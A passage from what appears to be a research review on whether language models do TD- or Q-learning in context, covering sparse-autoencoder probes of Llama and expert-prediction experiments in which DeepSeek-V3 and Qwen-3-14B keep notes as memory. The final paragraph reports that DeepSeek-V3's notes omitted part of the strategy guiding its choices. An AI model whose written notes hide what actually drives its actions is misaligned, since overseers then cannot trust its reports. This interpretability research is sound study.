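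They examined the model's internal vectors with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild those vectors from features, most of which are inactive at any one time. A feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted Q-learner's TD error, so the two shared about a third of their variance. The feature jumped when a reward or transition was unexpected. Turning it off made the model earn less reward and made the Q-learner fit its behavior less well, but turning off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not worsen the fit. Forcing the first feature to a negative value also weakened the signals for Q-values and TD errors in later layers.

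Similar signals appeared when the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 by 5 grid. It predicted the moves less well when the rewards in the transcript were random, so it was not just copying action sequences. Turning off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 made its predictions worse.

A third task had no rewards. The model read a random walk through a network of 15 named nodes and predicted the next node. Its features correlated more strongly with the successor representation, the expected number of future visits to each node, than with transition probabilities (0.62 against 0.49). A model could compute the successor representation from transition counts, so this alone is not evidence of TD learning. The error signals are stronger evidence, because the correlation was 0.60 for the TD error but only 0.18 for the surprise of a learner that counts transitions. Turning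 off the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, although a signal resembling the TD error soon reappeared in later layers.

This work goes beyond matching behaviour, because the features affect what the model does, and it makes it plausible that Llama performs some computation like TD learning. But the experiments don't trace how the model computes the error, or show that it then adds a fraction of that error to the stored value for one state and action. They also don't test for the maximum that distinguishes Q-learning from SARSA. The control feature was a weak comparison, since a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the task. Demircan and colleagues list the lack of a circuit-level explanation and the reliance on a single model as limitations.

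More recent work adds evidence that language models use rewards, but less evidence of how they use them. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) gave Qwen3-32B scores of 1 or 10 for its attempts at creative writing. Many attention heads put more weight on the high-scoring attempts, and others put more on the low-scoring ones. These are correlations, and they don't single out Q-learning, because any method that learns from scores has to tell good attempts from bad ones. Each attempt was also self-contained, so bootstrapping from a next state had no obvious role.

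*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) trains a language model to predict how well an attempt at a problem will turn out, given other attempts in its input. The prediction error falls as a power of the context size, with an exponent of about −0.16, so doubling the context lowers it by roughly 10%. The model has clearly learned to estimate values from experience, but it was trained directly to do so, and the result doesn't show whether it bootstraps, averages outcomes or does something else.

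Some behaviour also fits tabular Q-learning poorly. *Semantic Bandits* reports that the meaning of the options biases how language models explore, whereas a tabular learner treats the names of its actions as arbitrary. A table with nonzero initial values could model this bias, but the explanation would then rest on the model's prior knowledge as much as on Q-learning. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which language-model agents explored too little, favoured frequent actions and failed to act on knowledge they already had. The last failure is another reason not to assume that a model uses the information a probe can find in it.

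### Notes as a visible memory

Anand and colleagues also gave the expert-prediction problem to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B. Both are older models and ran without their thinking modes, so the results may not hold for current models. Each run had 100 rounds and four experts. The prompt described the task either abstractly or as weather forecasting, and did not mention any algorithm.

Given only the history of earlier rounds, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as a majority vote or a rule that follows whoever was right in the previous round. Letting it write a note after each round helped in most conditions. Its regret fell from 13.9 to 7.6 with one clearly superior expert and abstract wording, and from 17.5 to 5.0 with one misleading expert. The notes made little difference in the weather version when all the experts were similar.

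Qwen-3-14B could not fit the full history of 100 rounds and its notes into its context, so Anand and colleagues tested it with the note as its only memory. It did worse this way than with the plain history in all six conditions. With one superior expert and weather wording, its regret rose from 13.1 to 32.0. Its notes recorded only who had been right in the latest round, not a running total. The same construction applies to both models because both are transformers, but only one kept the counts that the algorithm needs.

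The format of DeepSeek-V3's notes also depended on the prompt. With one superior expert and the full history available, 21 of its 30 final notes in the weather version were running totals. In the abstract version, only 8 were running totals and 18 were lists of individual rounds. When the note was the model's only memory, 21 notes in the abstract version were running totals. This looks more like a model using whichever format is convenient for the situation than one running a fixed algorithm.

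Even DeepSeek-V3's readable notes left out some of what guided its choices. With a misleading expert and abstract wording, removing the history raised the model's regret from 5.0 to 11.3, even though it could still write notes. Anand and colleagues suggest that, with the full history, the model was partly predicting the opposite of what the expert said, but none of its notes described that strategy.
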